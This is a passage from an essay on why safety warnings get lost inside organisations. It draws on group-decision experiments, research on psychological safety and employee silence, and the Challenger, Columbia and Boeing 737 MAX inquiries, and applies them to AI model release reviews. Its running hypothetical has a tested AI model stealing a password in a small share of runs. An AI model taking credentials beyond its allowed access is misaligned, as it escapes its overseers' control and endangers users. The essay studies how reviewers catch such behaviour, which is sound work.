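In most of these experiments the students were equals, so the results on rank come from a handful of studies. Larson and colleagues (1996) had teams of a resident physician, an intern and a medical student diagnose patients after each member had watched a different version of a recorded interview. As usual, facts that all members had came up earlier and more often than facts that only one had. But the resident, who led the team, repeated more information than the others did, and increasingly repeated unique facts as the discussion went on. A senior person can evidently keep a junior colleague's observation under discussion by repeating it, but much then depends on that one person choosing to do so.

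Thomas-Hunt, Ogden and Neale (2003) studied groups in which some members already had social ties and others had none. The isolated members participated more in the discussion and emphasized their unique knowledge more than the connected members did. This may be because the connected members had relationships to protect, while the isolated members could still contribute by being useful.

Expertise helps a group pool information if every member knows who has it. Greitemeyer and colleagues report that pointing out where the unique information lay reduced the focus on common facts, but warning members that their information differed did not, and neither did holding the group accountable for its decision. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) likewise found that groups discussed more unique facts when everyone knew which member was the expert on which candidate, but not when each expert had been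 told privately. A contractor presumably gets little of this benefit in a safety review, even as the only person who has read the transcripts, because colleagues don't see them as an expert.

Disagreement within groups made the largest difference. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked participants which pilot candidate they preferred, then used the answers to form three-person groups. When all three members preferred the same inferior candidate, 2 of 28 groups chose the best one. When members disagreed but nobody preferred the best candidate, 12 of 46 groups chose that candidate. When members disagreed and one of them preferred the best candidate, 26 of 42 groups did.

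The groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, against 15 for the others, and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts instead of 54 per cent. Members in a minority of one contributed about as much as members of the majority. So a dissenter can be useful even when wrong. A reviewer who wants to delay a release over a trivial bug may keep the meeting going long enough for someone to mention the password.

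These numbers call for caution because the researchers couldn't decide at random who would favour the best candidate, and people who favoured it despite misleading evidence may have been unusually good judges or unusually persuasive. Stasser and Titus also did not find the benefit in 1985. One difference is that they handed out facts meant to divide each group, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues formed groups of people who really disagreed. Still, in both experiments a group did far better if someone already supported the right answer. That is reassuring only if a tester who holds the right view attends the meeting and speaks up.

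### From the laboratory to a safety review

Hidden profiles have also been tested on board members, which partly addresses the objection that students choosing imaginary professors have little in common with specialists deciding whether to release an AI model. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a hidden profile to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, most of them supervisors whose job is to monitor management. The task was to hire a manager. Beforehand, eight board members who saw all the facts had each picked the same candidate without difficulty. When groups of three worked from memory with the facts divided among them, only 8 of 42 chose that candidate.

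That is 19 per cent, about the same as the students in 1985. In 35 groups, at least two members began with the same favourite, and 29 of those groups chose it. The board members were satisfied with how they had decided and fairly confident that they were right, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Groups that decided faster felt more confident. An executive's sense that a review went smoothly is therefore poor evidence that it was thorough.

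Experience of making decisions doesn't seem to be enough, but the board members had half an hour to do an unfamiliar exercise. Colleagues who know each other may do better. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the culprit in a fictional crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups containing people who knew each other did best when the crucial clues were scattered among members. An AI developer's staff mostly know each other, though perhaps not across departments.

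Safety reviewers also have documents and, usually, more than half an hour. The results from Lightle's 12 successful groups suggest that documents matter a great deal if they contain the important fact. A review lasting weeks gives people time to look things up, rerun a test and ask the person who saw the problem, but it also gives them time to settle on a view before the last evidence arrives. No experiment described here lasted long enough to show which effect is stronger.

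In other ways, a real review is harder. In these experiments, the person with the unique fact always takes part in the discussion and has the same vote as everyone else, unlike the contractor. Experimenters also often tell groups that one option is clearly best, whereas nobody can prove that a release is a mistake when the decision is made. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups focused even more on facts that everyone already had when a task had no demonstrably correct answer, though only four studies covered that case.

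The failure rates from these experiments shouldn't be applied to release decisions, because experimenters build the tasks so that the common facts mislead, and in ordinary life what everyone knows is often a decent guide. Suppose that one release decision in 20 resembles a hidden profile, an invented figure, and that reviewers get 80 per cent of those wrong. Then 4 per cent of all release decisions would go wrong for this reason. Nobody knows the real proportion of release decisions that resemble hidden profiles, though it is probably higher where more people see the scores than the transcripts.

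Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero raised a more basic objection in 2004. They argued that research on hidden profiles treats group members as cooperative people who leave information out because they forget it or don't get round to mentioning it, when in practice members have their own aims and choose what to mention, to whom, and how to put it. A team lead whose promotion depends on the launch may remember the transcripts but describe them as "minor permission issues", and a tester may stay quiet for now to avoid annoying the team lead.

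The experiments can't show how often people withhold information on purpose, because their participants had almost nothing to lose by speaking. Lightle's students were paid more if their group got the answer right, and their full checklists suggest that they told each other whatever they could remember. Letting them bring their notes worked, but it wouldn't help if a tester had left the password out of the notes because of the contract renewal.

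## Workplace research on who speaks up and who stays silent

Employees have reasons to keep quiet that students choosing imaginary job candidates do not. Their managers decide their pay and promotion, and they must keep working with anyone they contradict. Researchers have studied the effects of these pressures mainly by sending people questionnaires about their jobs.

Voice means raising a concern with someone who could act on it, and silence means knowingly withholding it. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, 2025) uses much the same definitions. By these definitions, a contractor who mentions the stolen password only to a friend at lunch has stayed silent, but not one who never noticed it.

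### Measuring how safe people feel

The most popular explanation of voice and silence is psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or objecting. Researchers measure it by asking members to rate statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and averaging the answers. NovoPsych's *Team Psychological Safety (TPS-7)* (2025) uses a seven-point scale. A person's score rises if they agree that members "are able to bring up problems and tough issues" and falls if they agree that the team holds mistakes against people.

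A surprising result led Amy Edmondson to develop the measure at Harvard. In the early 1990s she worked alongside medical investigators who were counting drug errors in hospitals. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, reported that across eight nursing units, the investigators detected more errors where nurses thought more highly of their manager and their unit. She had expected better-run units to have fewer errors.

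Edmondson's explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to report errors. One nurse told her that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse in another unit of the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson describes this willingness as a feature of small work groups, which can differ widely within one hospital.

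Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 15, while a unit with more frightened staff makes 30 and reports six. An administrator who sees only the reports will conclude that the second unit is more than twice as safe. An AI developer that judges safety by counting the concerns its testers file could make the same mistake. The study covered only eight units, though, so it is hard to rule out that some of the well-liked managers ran units that really did make more errors.

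Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, tested the idea on a larger scale at an office furniture company. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams and separately asked managers who received each team's work to rate the team. Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.80 with members' ratings of their team's learning behavior, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, and 0.60 with the managers' ratings of it. The managers also rated the performance of psychologically safer teams higher (a correlation of 0.47), apparently because those teams learned more.

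In her interviews at the company, she heard about behavior close to that of Prendergast's yes-men. A member of one management team said that people there tried to work out what the team leader wanted to hear before saying what they thought.

Members of the same team mostly agreed about how safe it was to speak up, so researchers average their answers. But an average can hide a low score from the one person who has something to report. If nine members of a team answer 6 out of 7 and a contractor answers 2, the average is 5.6, above the furniture company's typical 5.25.

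### How strong the link is

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. The table gives its main correlations for individuals, adjusted for the imprecision of questionnaires. The last column uses each correlation to estimate what percentage of the people who feel safer than the median person would also be above the median on the other measure. This estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and 50 per cent would mean no relation.

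| Measure compared with psychological safety | Correlation | Share above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 71% |
| Sharing information | 0.52 | 67% |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 64% |
| Voice | 0.31 | 60% |

Of the four, voice matters most for a safety review but has the weakest link. Even here, voice mostly meant suggesting improvements to how people work, which is easier than telling a manager that a launch should be delayed.

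The true links may be weaker still. Only 13 per cent of the correlations that Frazier and colleagues collected compared answers from different people. In the rest, the same person usually rated both their psychological safety and the outcome, so a good mood could raise both ratings. Correlations were 27 per cent higher when one person gave both answers at one sitting than when the answers came from different people at different times. Published studies also found a much stronger link with task performance (0.54) than unpublished ones (0.19), which suggests that weak results are less likely to be published.

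Most worryingly, the correlation between psychological safety and task performance was 0.40 when someone judged the performance but 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure, such as course results. A correlation of 0.07 would put 52 per cent of the safer half above the median for performance. So psychological safety clearly goes with a feeling that things are going well, but the evidence that it improves measurable results is much weaker.

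### Who stays silent

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees about speaking up at work in 2003. About 85 per cent remembered at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as a complainer or troublemaker, followed by fear of damaging a relationship. About a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment.

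The 85 per cent is the share of people who have ever withheld a concern, not the share of concerns that go unspoken. If each person had ten important concerns over a career and an 83 per cent chance of raising each one, about 85 per cent of people would still have withheld at least one. If each person had only two such concerns, the same result would imply a 39 per cent chance of raising each one. The interviews are therefore much better evidence about why people stay silent than about how often they do.

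Many of these people had never seen anyone suffer for speaking up. James Detert and Edmondson argued in 2011 that employees follow unspoken rules about when speech is dangerous, which they pick up over years of dealing with people in authority and carry from job to job. Starting from interviews with nearly 200 people at a high-technology company, they identified five such beliefs:

- The boss helped to create the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
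- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms careers.

Employees learn these rules under earlier managers and apply them even to a new manager who has never punished anyone. The rules also make a manager's promise of an "open door" less useful, since employees who believe them will think they need complete proof before raising a concern.

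Rank also affects how safe people feel speaking up. Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff of 23 neonatal intensive care units in 2006. Doctors generally felt safest, nurses less safe, and respiratory therapists, who ranked below both, least safe. In units whose leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions, the lower-ranking staff felt nearly as safe as the doctors. Staff who felt safer were also more involved in improving the unit's care. Respiratory therapists spend much of the day watching how babies breathe, so a unit that does not hear from them loses unique information.

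Tenure, as distinct from rank, may affect who speaks up. *The Field Guide to Psychological Safety*, an index of research for practitioners, summarises a study that followed employees over time and found that new recruits felt safer than longer-serving colleagues, then lost that feeling as they stayed. This fits the idea that people learn to stay silent at work. It also gives a developer a reason to ask new testers in their first few months what looks odd to them, before they have learned which questions are unwelcome.

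Employees who expect speaking up to count against them are sometimes right. In one field study and two experiments, Ethan Burris (2012) compared employees who spoke up to challenge existing practices with employees who spoke up to support them. Managers saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening, rated their performance lower, and were less likely to back their ideas.

Burris's result is relevant to two points where information can be lost. A tester who expects a poor rating may stay silent, and if the tester speaks anyway, the manager may discount the concern because of how it sounded. The safest way to raise a concern is presumably to present it as help with a goal the manager already has, such as avoiding an embarrassing recall. But a concern softened in this way could read like a suggestion, and someone more senior could treat it like any other suggestion.

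### Fear and futility

Some people stay silent because they are afraid, and others because they think speaking up is pointless. These two kinds of silence can look identical to an observer, but they need different remedies.

In an invented example, a tester values stopping a bad release at 100 points and speaks up only if the chance of success, multiplied by 100, exceeds the personal harm from speaking up. A frightened tester sees a 20 per cent chance of success and 30 points of harm, so stays silent, but would speak if the harm were halved. A resigned tester sees a 2 per cent chance of success and only 5 points of harm. This tester would stay silent even if the harm were halved, but would speak after learning that one report in ten changes a decision.

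In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) argue that speaking up and staying silent are separate behaviours with separate causes. They tie speaking up to the psychological system that makes people pursue rewards, and silence to the one that makes people avoid harm. They tested this on results from 162 papers and in a survey that followed employees for six months. How often people spoke up depended more on whether they thought they had influence than on whether they felt safe, and the reverse was true of how much they held back.

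Speaking up and staying silent are "virtually independent" behaviours, according to Research Square's plain summary of the research. The same person can do both because people have many concerns. A tester may report nineteen small bugs in a month, and so score high for voice, but keep quiet about the most important problem, which involves a password. A colleague who reports nothing may have nothing to report. A company that asks only how often its staff speak up therefore learns almost nothing about what they are holding back.

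This may also explain why voice correlates only modestly with psychological safety in Frazier's table. Feeling safe removes a reason to hide things, but people also need some reason to think their manager will act.

People also stay silent for reasons other than fear or futility. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) includes silence meant to help others, such as protecting a colleague or keeping a confidence. A conscientious tester could keep quiet for this reason at a company that restricts information about unreleased models. *The Field Guide* also lists diffident silence, which comes from self-doubt. This is probably the closest match for the contractor who assumes that the permanent staff already know about the password. A promise not to retaliate would do little to get either the tester or the contractor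 to speak up.

### Trying to change it

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Psychological safety may lead people to speak up, but people who speak up without being harmed will also start to feel safe, and a good manager could cause both. Only experiments can separate these explanations, and few exist.

In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (2022), Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe describe an experiment at the drug maker Sandoz, then part of Novartis. They randomly divided about 1,000 teams into three groups. Emails encouraged managers in the first group to meet each employee one-to-one every week and discuss what mattered to that person, such as career hopes or relationships in the team. Managers in the second group were also encouraged to hold weekly one-to-one meetings, but to discuss whatever was getting in the way of the employee's work. Managers in the third group heard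 only that the company was studying meeting habits.

After six weeks, psychological safety had risen 1.8 points more in the first group than among teams whose managers got no advice. Teams had started at about 83 on a scale that ran to 100. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the effect is probably real but small. Teams that had started in the lowest third gained 4.4 points. Talking about obstacles to work had a smaller average effect that could easily be due to chance, though it helped teams that had started in the middle third. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Castro and colleagues add that the meetings worked particularly well for junior leaders.

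This is a decent gain from a few emails. But the researchers measured team safety by asking whether the team valued differing views and whether people felt safe giving colleagues feedback, and neither involves much danger. A separate survey about the whole company included a statement closer to the tester's problem: "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences." Agreement with it rose by about 0.2 points (interval roughly −1.6 to 2.1), which is indistinguishable from zero but also consistent with a gain as large as the one within teams.

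Employees may have come to trust their own manager while remaining just as wary of everyone above. That would help a concern reach the manager, but it wouldn't help it get any higher. Nobody counted how many problems people reported during the six weeks, so the trial can't show whether anyone raised something they would otherwise have withheld.

Fernández Castro (2025), in *Managing Culture*, describes a more recent trial that did measure behaviour. Staff in 78 branches of a Ugandan bank voted for the colleagues who helped them most, and the bank publicly honoured the winners in half the branches, chosen at random. When it later invited staff to contribute expert advice for colleagues, people in those branches were 21 per cent more likely to do so after two months and 25 per cent more likely after six. A smaller repeat at another bank found a 13 per cent increase in willingness to help, though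 this result could more plausibly be due to chance than the first.

The bank also varied who would find out that an employee had contributed. When the contribution would stay private, 44 per cent of staff in the honoured branches took part, compared with 43 per cent in the others. The award increased contributions by 15 per cent when colleagues would know and by 30 per cent when top management would. Staff were evidently responding to how they would look. But an objection to a launch may not make a person look good the way advice for struggling colleagues does. A developer might change that by publicly praising testers for useful warnings, though this would probably not encourage confidential reports. The trial also did not require anyone to contradict a boss.

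### Whether a team can feel too safe

Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli reported in 2023 that in routine jobs, performance rose with psychological safety up to a point and then fell. They suggested that people who feel very safe may spend time experimenting, or worry less about mistakes, when the job mainly requires them to follow a procedure. The decline was weaker where team members held one another accountable.

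Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey replied to this kind of criticism in 2025 that psychological safety and high standards are separate, and that a good team has both. Edmondson had already written in 1999 that she did not mean "a careless sense of permissiveness". This is a fair defence of the concept but a weaker one of the questionnaire, because people on a team that discusses every mistake and on one that ignores them could both truthfully answer that nobody holds mistakes against them.

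Frazier and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Matthew Pearsall and Aleksander Ellis, which found that teams whose members judged actions by their results were more likely to cheat when they felt psychologically safe. A team member who feels safe suggesting anything also feels safe suggesting that the team skip a test.

A safety review includes routine work, such as reading 400 transcripts in the same way, and open-ended work, such as deciding what two strange ones mean. The criticism applies mostly to the routine work, so it gives a developer little reason to worry that its testers will feel too free to question a release, particularly if they are on short contracts.

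### The position of a junior safety tester

The contractor with the two transcripts has most of the disadvantages identified in this research: low rank, an insecure job and a concern that challenges a plan senior people have already made. *The Field Guide* describes a pilot study that found a correlation of 0.63 between the strength of employment protections and confidence in giving the boss bad news. It also describes a survey in which 81.5 per cent of respondents felt less safe raising concerns during upheavals such as a restructuring. Both results are preliminary but in the expected direction, and the second is relevant because AI developers reorganise often.

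The belief that nobody should speak without solid data could be especially harmful in safety reviews. If a model steals a password in 0.5 per cent of runs, a tester who wants ten examples before speaking up will have to read about 2,000 transcripts. At ninety seconds each, that takes 50 hours, and the launch may be two days away. A team lead could save most of that time by saying in advance that one strange transcript is enough to start a conversation.

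The team lead probably has the most influence over whether the contractor speaks up. SIOP's *The Bridge*, a research summary from a professional society of workplace psychologists, calls leadership one of the best-supported influences on whether employees speak up, and links hostile supervisors to employees speaking up less. But if the contractor thinks speaking up is futile, a kind team lead won't be enough. Telling testers what happened to their last few concerns, including those executives considered and rejected, would help more. A tester who knows that the chief executive read a report and overrode it has less reason to think reports go unread.

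None of this research gives a value for *s*, the chance that someone who notices a danger speaks up. The 80 per cent used earlier could be far too high for a contractor and about right for a respected senior engineer. Estimating *s* would require a record of both what people noticed and what they reported, which researchers almost never have. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* reports that all 217 studies it covers, found in a search in late 2021, relied on self-reports rather than observed behaviour.

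Even a perfect measure of *s* would not show whether the speaker was right. Researchers usually count mistaken and correct warnings equally as voice. Suppose a developer persuades its testers to raise 30 concerns a month instead of ten, and only one of the extra 20 is serious. The change may be well worthwhile if someone has time to check every concern. But if the same two reviewers spend a third as long on each, they could miss a serious concern that they would have caught before.

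The surveys also do not usually follow a concern after someone has raised it. If the contractor tells a friendly team lead about the password and feels better for it, both will give their team the same high score even if an engineer then records the password as "occasional permission workarounds".

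## Accident inquiries into warnings that did not stop a decision

Unlike survey researchers, accident investigators can follow one concern from the person who first had it to the people who made the decision. They can obtain emails and meeting notes and question everyone involved. Their reports on two space shuttles and an airliner show in unusual detail how warnings fail.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal a gap. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued that it was too cold to launch.

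The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces what happened to their argument. Thiokol reported to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Marshall's managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, and Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight.

Marshall already knew that the seals were a problem. After an O-ring failed to seal on a flight in 1985, NASA placed a formal restriction on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, waived it six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the restriction or the waivers. Mulloy's project didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich never received the reports that would otherwise have gone to him automatically.

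On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C). The engineers told Marshall they were worried in a first call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested telling Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into and decided not to tell Aldrich.

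A second call began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, explained that a cold O-ring might seal too late. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, but that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, then recommended not launching below 53°F.

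George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty.

During the break, Boisjoly showed his managers photographs of soot from earlier flights, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for them. Both gave up when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then decided among themselves to recommend launching.

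When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol had muted its line during the break, so NASA's managers had not heard its engineers object to the reversal.

| Who | What reached them |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's four managers | The engineers' full argument, with photographs |
| Marshall's managers on the call | The charts and the first recommendation, then a signed reversal |
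| William Lucas, director of Marshall | News that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that it was resolved |
| Arnold Aldrich | A late-night call from Mulloy and Reinartz about the ships that would recover the boosters |
| Jesse Moore | Nothing about the O-rings |

So the concern did not get as far up as Aldrich and Moore. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

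On the morning of the launch, a crew inspecting the launch pad for ice measured about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right-hand booster, the one that failed. The crew didn't report the reading because NASA had no rule about the temperature of that surface.

The decision by Thiokol's four managers is harder to classify, because they had heard everything. The commission concluded that the managers changed their position to please a major customer, which would make the decision an override. But Mason and Lund remembered an unemotional discussion in which they judged that a damaged O-ring would still seal and that a second one would back it up, which would mean they discounted the concern.

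Lund's testimony suggests a reason. He said that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". This is like raising the threshold for stopping a release in the earlier worked example from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Under that standard, Boisjoly could have convinced everyone that the chance of disaster was 30 per cent without stopping the launch.

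Thiokol also had something close to a veto, since Hardy had said he wouldn't launch over its objection. But Thiokol's managers could withdraw that objection without the engineers' consent. A rule that lets a department head block the release of an AI model could have a similar weakness if the tester who found the danger has no say in whether the department head backs down.

### Why the engineers' evidence looked weak

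The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Her central idea is the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept results that their original design didn't allow for. Engineers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings at all. When it did, they analysed the damage, found that the seal had some margin left, and flew again, and each safe flight made the next one easier to approve.

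On this view, the engineers spoke up, and their listeners applied the usual standards of a technical review, which gave more weight to numbers than to impressions. By those standards, Boisjoly's photographs and his sense that something was wrong were weak evidence. The launch could therefore go ahead without anyone being reckless or frightened.

The engineers had also helped to set the standard they now had to argue against. Boisjoly told the commission that the chart summarising his main worries came unchanged from an earlier presentation in Washington. That presentation had also given reasons for continuing to fly.

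Vaughan's account explains better than the commission's why Marshall's managers could sincerely find the argument weak, but it explains less well why they demanded proof of danger. Lund and Boisjoly both said this demand reversed normal practice, so the managers weren't simply following established norms that night.

Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, put more of the blame on the charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that none of the 13 charts Thiokol sent to NASA plotted damage against temperature for every flight. He drew a graph that did. It shows damage on all the coldest flights, and the temperature forecast for Challenger's launch is far below any of theirs. He claimed that nobody who saw this graph would have dared to launch.

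Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' argument. They said the engineers did not have all the temperatures he used, and that his graph mixed O-ring temperatures from past flights with the forecast air temperature for Challenger. They also said the graph combined different kinds of damage in one score, although the engineers were mainly worried about gas getting past the seal.

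The reply is a convincing defence of the engineers, who had a few hours to prepare and did recommend against launching. But Tufte was right that the flights without damage mattered. The commission later counted damage on three of the 20 flights with O-rings at 66°F or above, and on all four colder flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300.

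On the call the night before the Challenger launch, people compared only the flights with O-ring damage. One had launched at 53°F and another at 75°F, so temperature seemed to matter little. Most of the evidence that it did matter came from 17 warmer flights without O-ring damage, which the comparison left out.

A better graph would at least have answered the demand for numbers, but it might not have changed the decision. As in the hidden-profile experiments, people who already had a preference might have kept it even after seeing all the evidence. A manager who wanted to launch could have objected that four cold flights are a small sample.

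### Columbia

In the second shuttle accident, the warnings came after launch. During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Sixteen days later, during re-entry, hot gas got into the damaged wing. The shuttle broke up and all seven crew members died.

NASA's original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding foam that could endanger the shuttle. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to regard the damage as something to repair between flights. The board invited Vaughan to testify, according to a transcript of its hearing.

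By the end of the inquiry, investigators knew of six earlier flights that had lost foam from the same part of the tank. Their six safe landings are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. Even if each flight had a 39 per cent chance of disaster, all six would have a 5 per cent chance of landing safely.

The last of the six flights was three months earlier. NASA managers agreed to keep flying before fixing the foam loss, on the grounds that foam had never caused serious harm. Linda Ham, who led the team managing Columbia's mission, attended the review that accepted this reasoning. During Columbia's flight she looked at the reasoning again and told her boss by email that it "was lousy then and still is". The board found that neither of them had questioned it at the review.

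Engineers spotted the foam strike the day after launch, but their pictures didn't show how badly the wing was damaged. They wanted the military to photograph it in orbit. Three requests went up through three different channels:

- Bob Page, who led the group that studied launch photographs, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site.
- Bob White, a manager at a contractor, telephoned Lambert Austin, a manager in Houston, on behalf of staff who were analysing the damage.
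- Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-led that analysis, emailed his own department's management, asking whether NASA could "beg" for outside help.

Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department. When Ham heard about it, she asked several managers, but not the team analysing the damage, whether anyone had a formal "requirement" for the pictures. None of the managers did, and NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

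Wald and Schwartz reported in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (2003) that the breakdown left the mission team's leader unaware of the three requests. The board's report, published later that month, partly corrects this. Austin had telephoned Ham about the requests that he and Hale had started, so she knew that somebody wanted pictures, but perhaps not who or why. According to CBS News, Ham said that none of the engineers approached her and that she couldn't find out who was asking.

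Managers told the engineers that they could have pictures only if they had a "mandatory need". When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The engineers had to prove that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it.

Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding his managers of NASA's safety posters, which told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but didn't send it. He told the board he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day someone from Mission Control offered to pursue the request through another channel, but he declined because he thought the managers had made up their minds.

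Rocha had already asked for the pictures in writing and warned that without them the answer could be anywhere from acceptable to "horrible". But he held back his opinion that the refusal was a serious mistake. Other team members told the board that they might have faced ridicule if they had pressed their concerns.

Meanwhile, the team estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. Its makers had tested it on debris of up to three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the wing's heat-resistant tiles, but the team decided that the model overestimated the depth. A similar method indicated that the foam might have broken through the panels at the front of the wing, but the team explained that result away too.

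On the morning of 24 January, the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the mission. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The team said its analysis didn't show a danger to the flight, but stressed that it didn't know where the foam had hit and that the model wasn't built for debris of this size.

An hour later, McCormack summarised this for Ham's team from memory, without the charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it hit, but didn't say that the model was being used far outside its tested range. Ham restated his conclusion as "no catastrophic damage", and then described the issue as one of repairs after landing. Nobody asked a technical question. Some people listening by telephone couldn't hear part of the discussion, and the official minutes did not mention the foam.

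The request for pictures was lost on the way up, Rocha did not voice his strongest objection, and the engineers' doubts sounded weaker with each retelling. But the engineers had also discounted the most alarming evidence themselves. On 26 January Rocha wrote that there was no danger to the flight. When a manager asked several engineers the next day whether they agreed, all of them did. Even from a perfect summary, Ham would have learned that the shuttle was probably safe, but she would have had a much better reason to check.

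Ham had also said early in the mission that little could be done about any damage. If that were true, the pictures would not have affected the decision. The board described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home, and criticised managers for assuming, without looking into it, that nothing could be done.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that Challenger and Columbia were both lost partly because of NASA's organisation. If the board was right, replacing Ham or Mulloy would not have been enough to prevent the accidents. Before both accidents, managers demanded proof of danger, and NASA had grown used to a problem that shuttles had survived for years. NASA later adopted formal procedures for dissent.

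### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote based on about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, maintained that the plane had complied with the rules.

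Several people at Boeing had seen parts of the problem. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2015 an employee emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design even though it had this vulnerability.

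In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and allowed it to act at lower speeds. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, had by then asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. That November he told a colleague in a private message that the software was "running rampant" in the simulator, and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. He didn't correct what he had told them. (Prosecutors later charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him.)

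The committee found that the 737 MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The test result and the question about the sensor did not reach him. Colleagues who understood those facts may have discounted them, since they expected sensor failures to be rare and pilots to cope. According to AirInsight (2020), a trade publication, the committee found that Boeing either dealt inadequately with internal concerns about MCAS or dismissed them.

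JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that another of the committee's themes was a "culture of concealment". Deliberate concealment doesn't fit neatly among the points of loss. An employee who understands a danger and hides it from the regulator to protect a schedule has in effect made the regulator's decision, and better meetings would have done little to prevent that.

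At least one complaint reached a senior manager intact. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the 737, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that overworked staff were making mistakes, and urged him to stop the production line. The two met, but production continued. Pierson's warning was overridden, but it was about manufacturing, whereas the crashes involved the design of the software.

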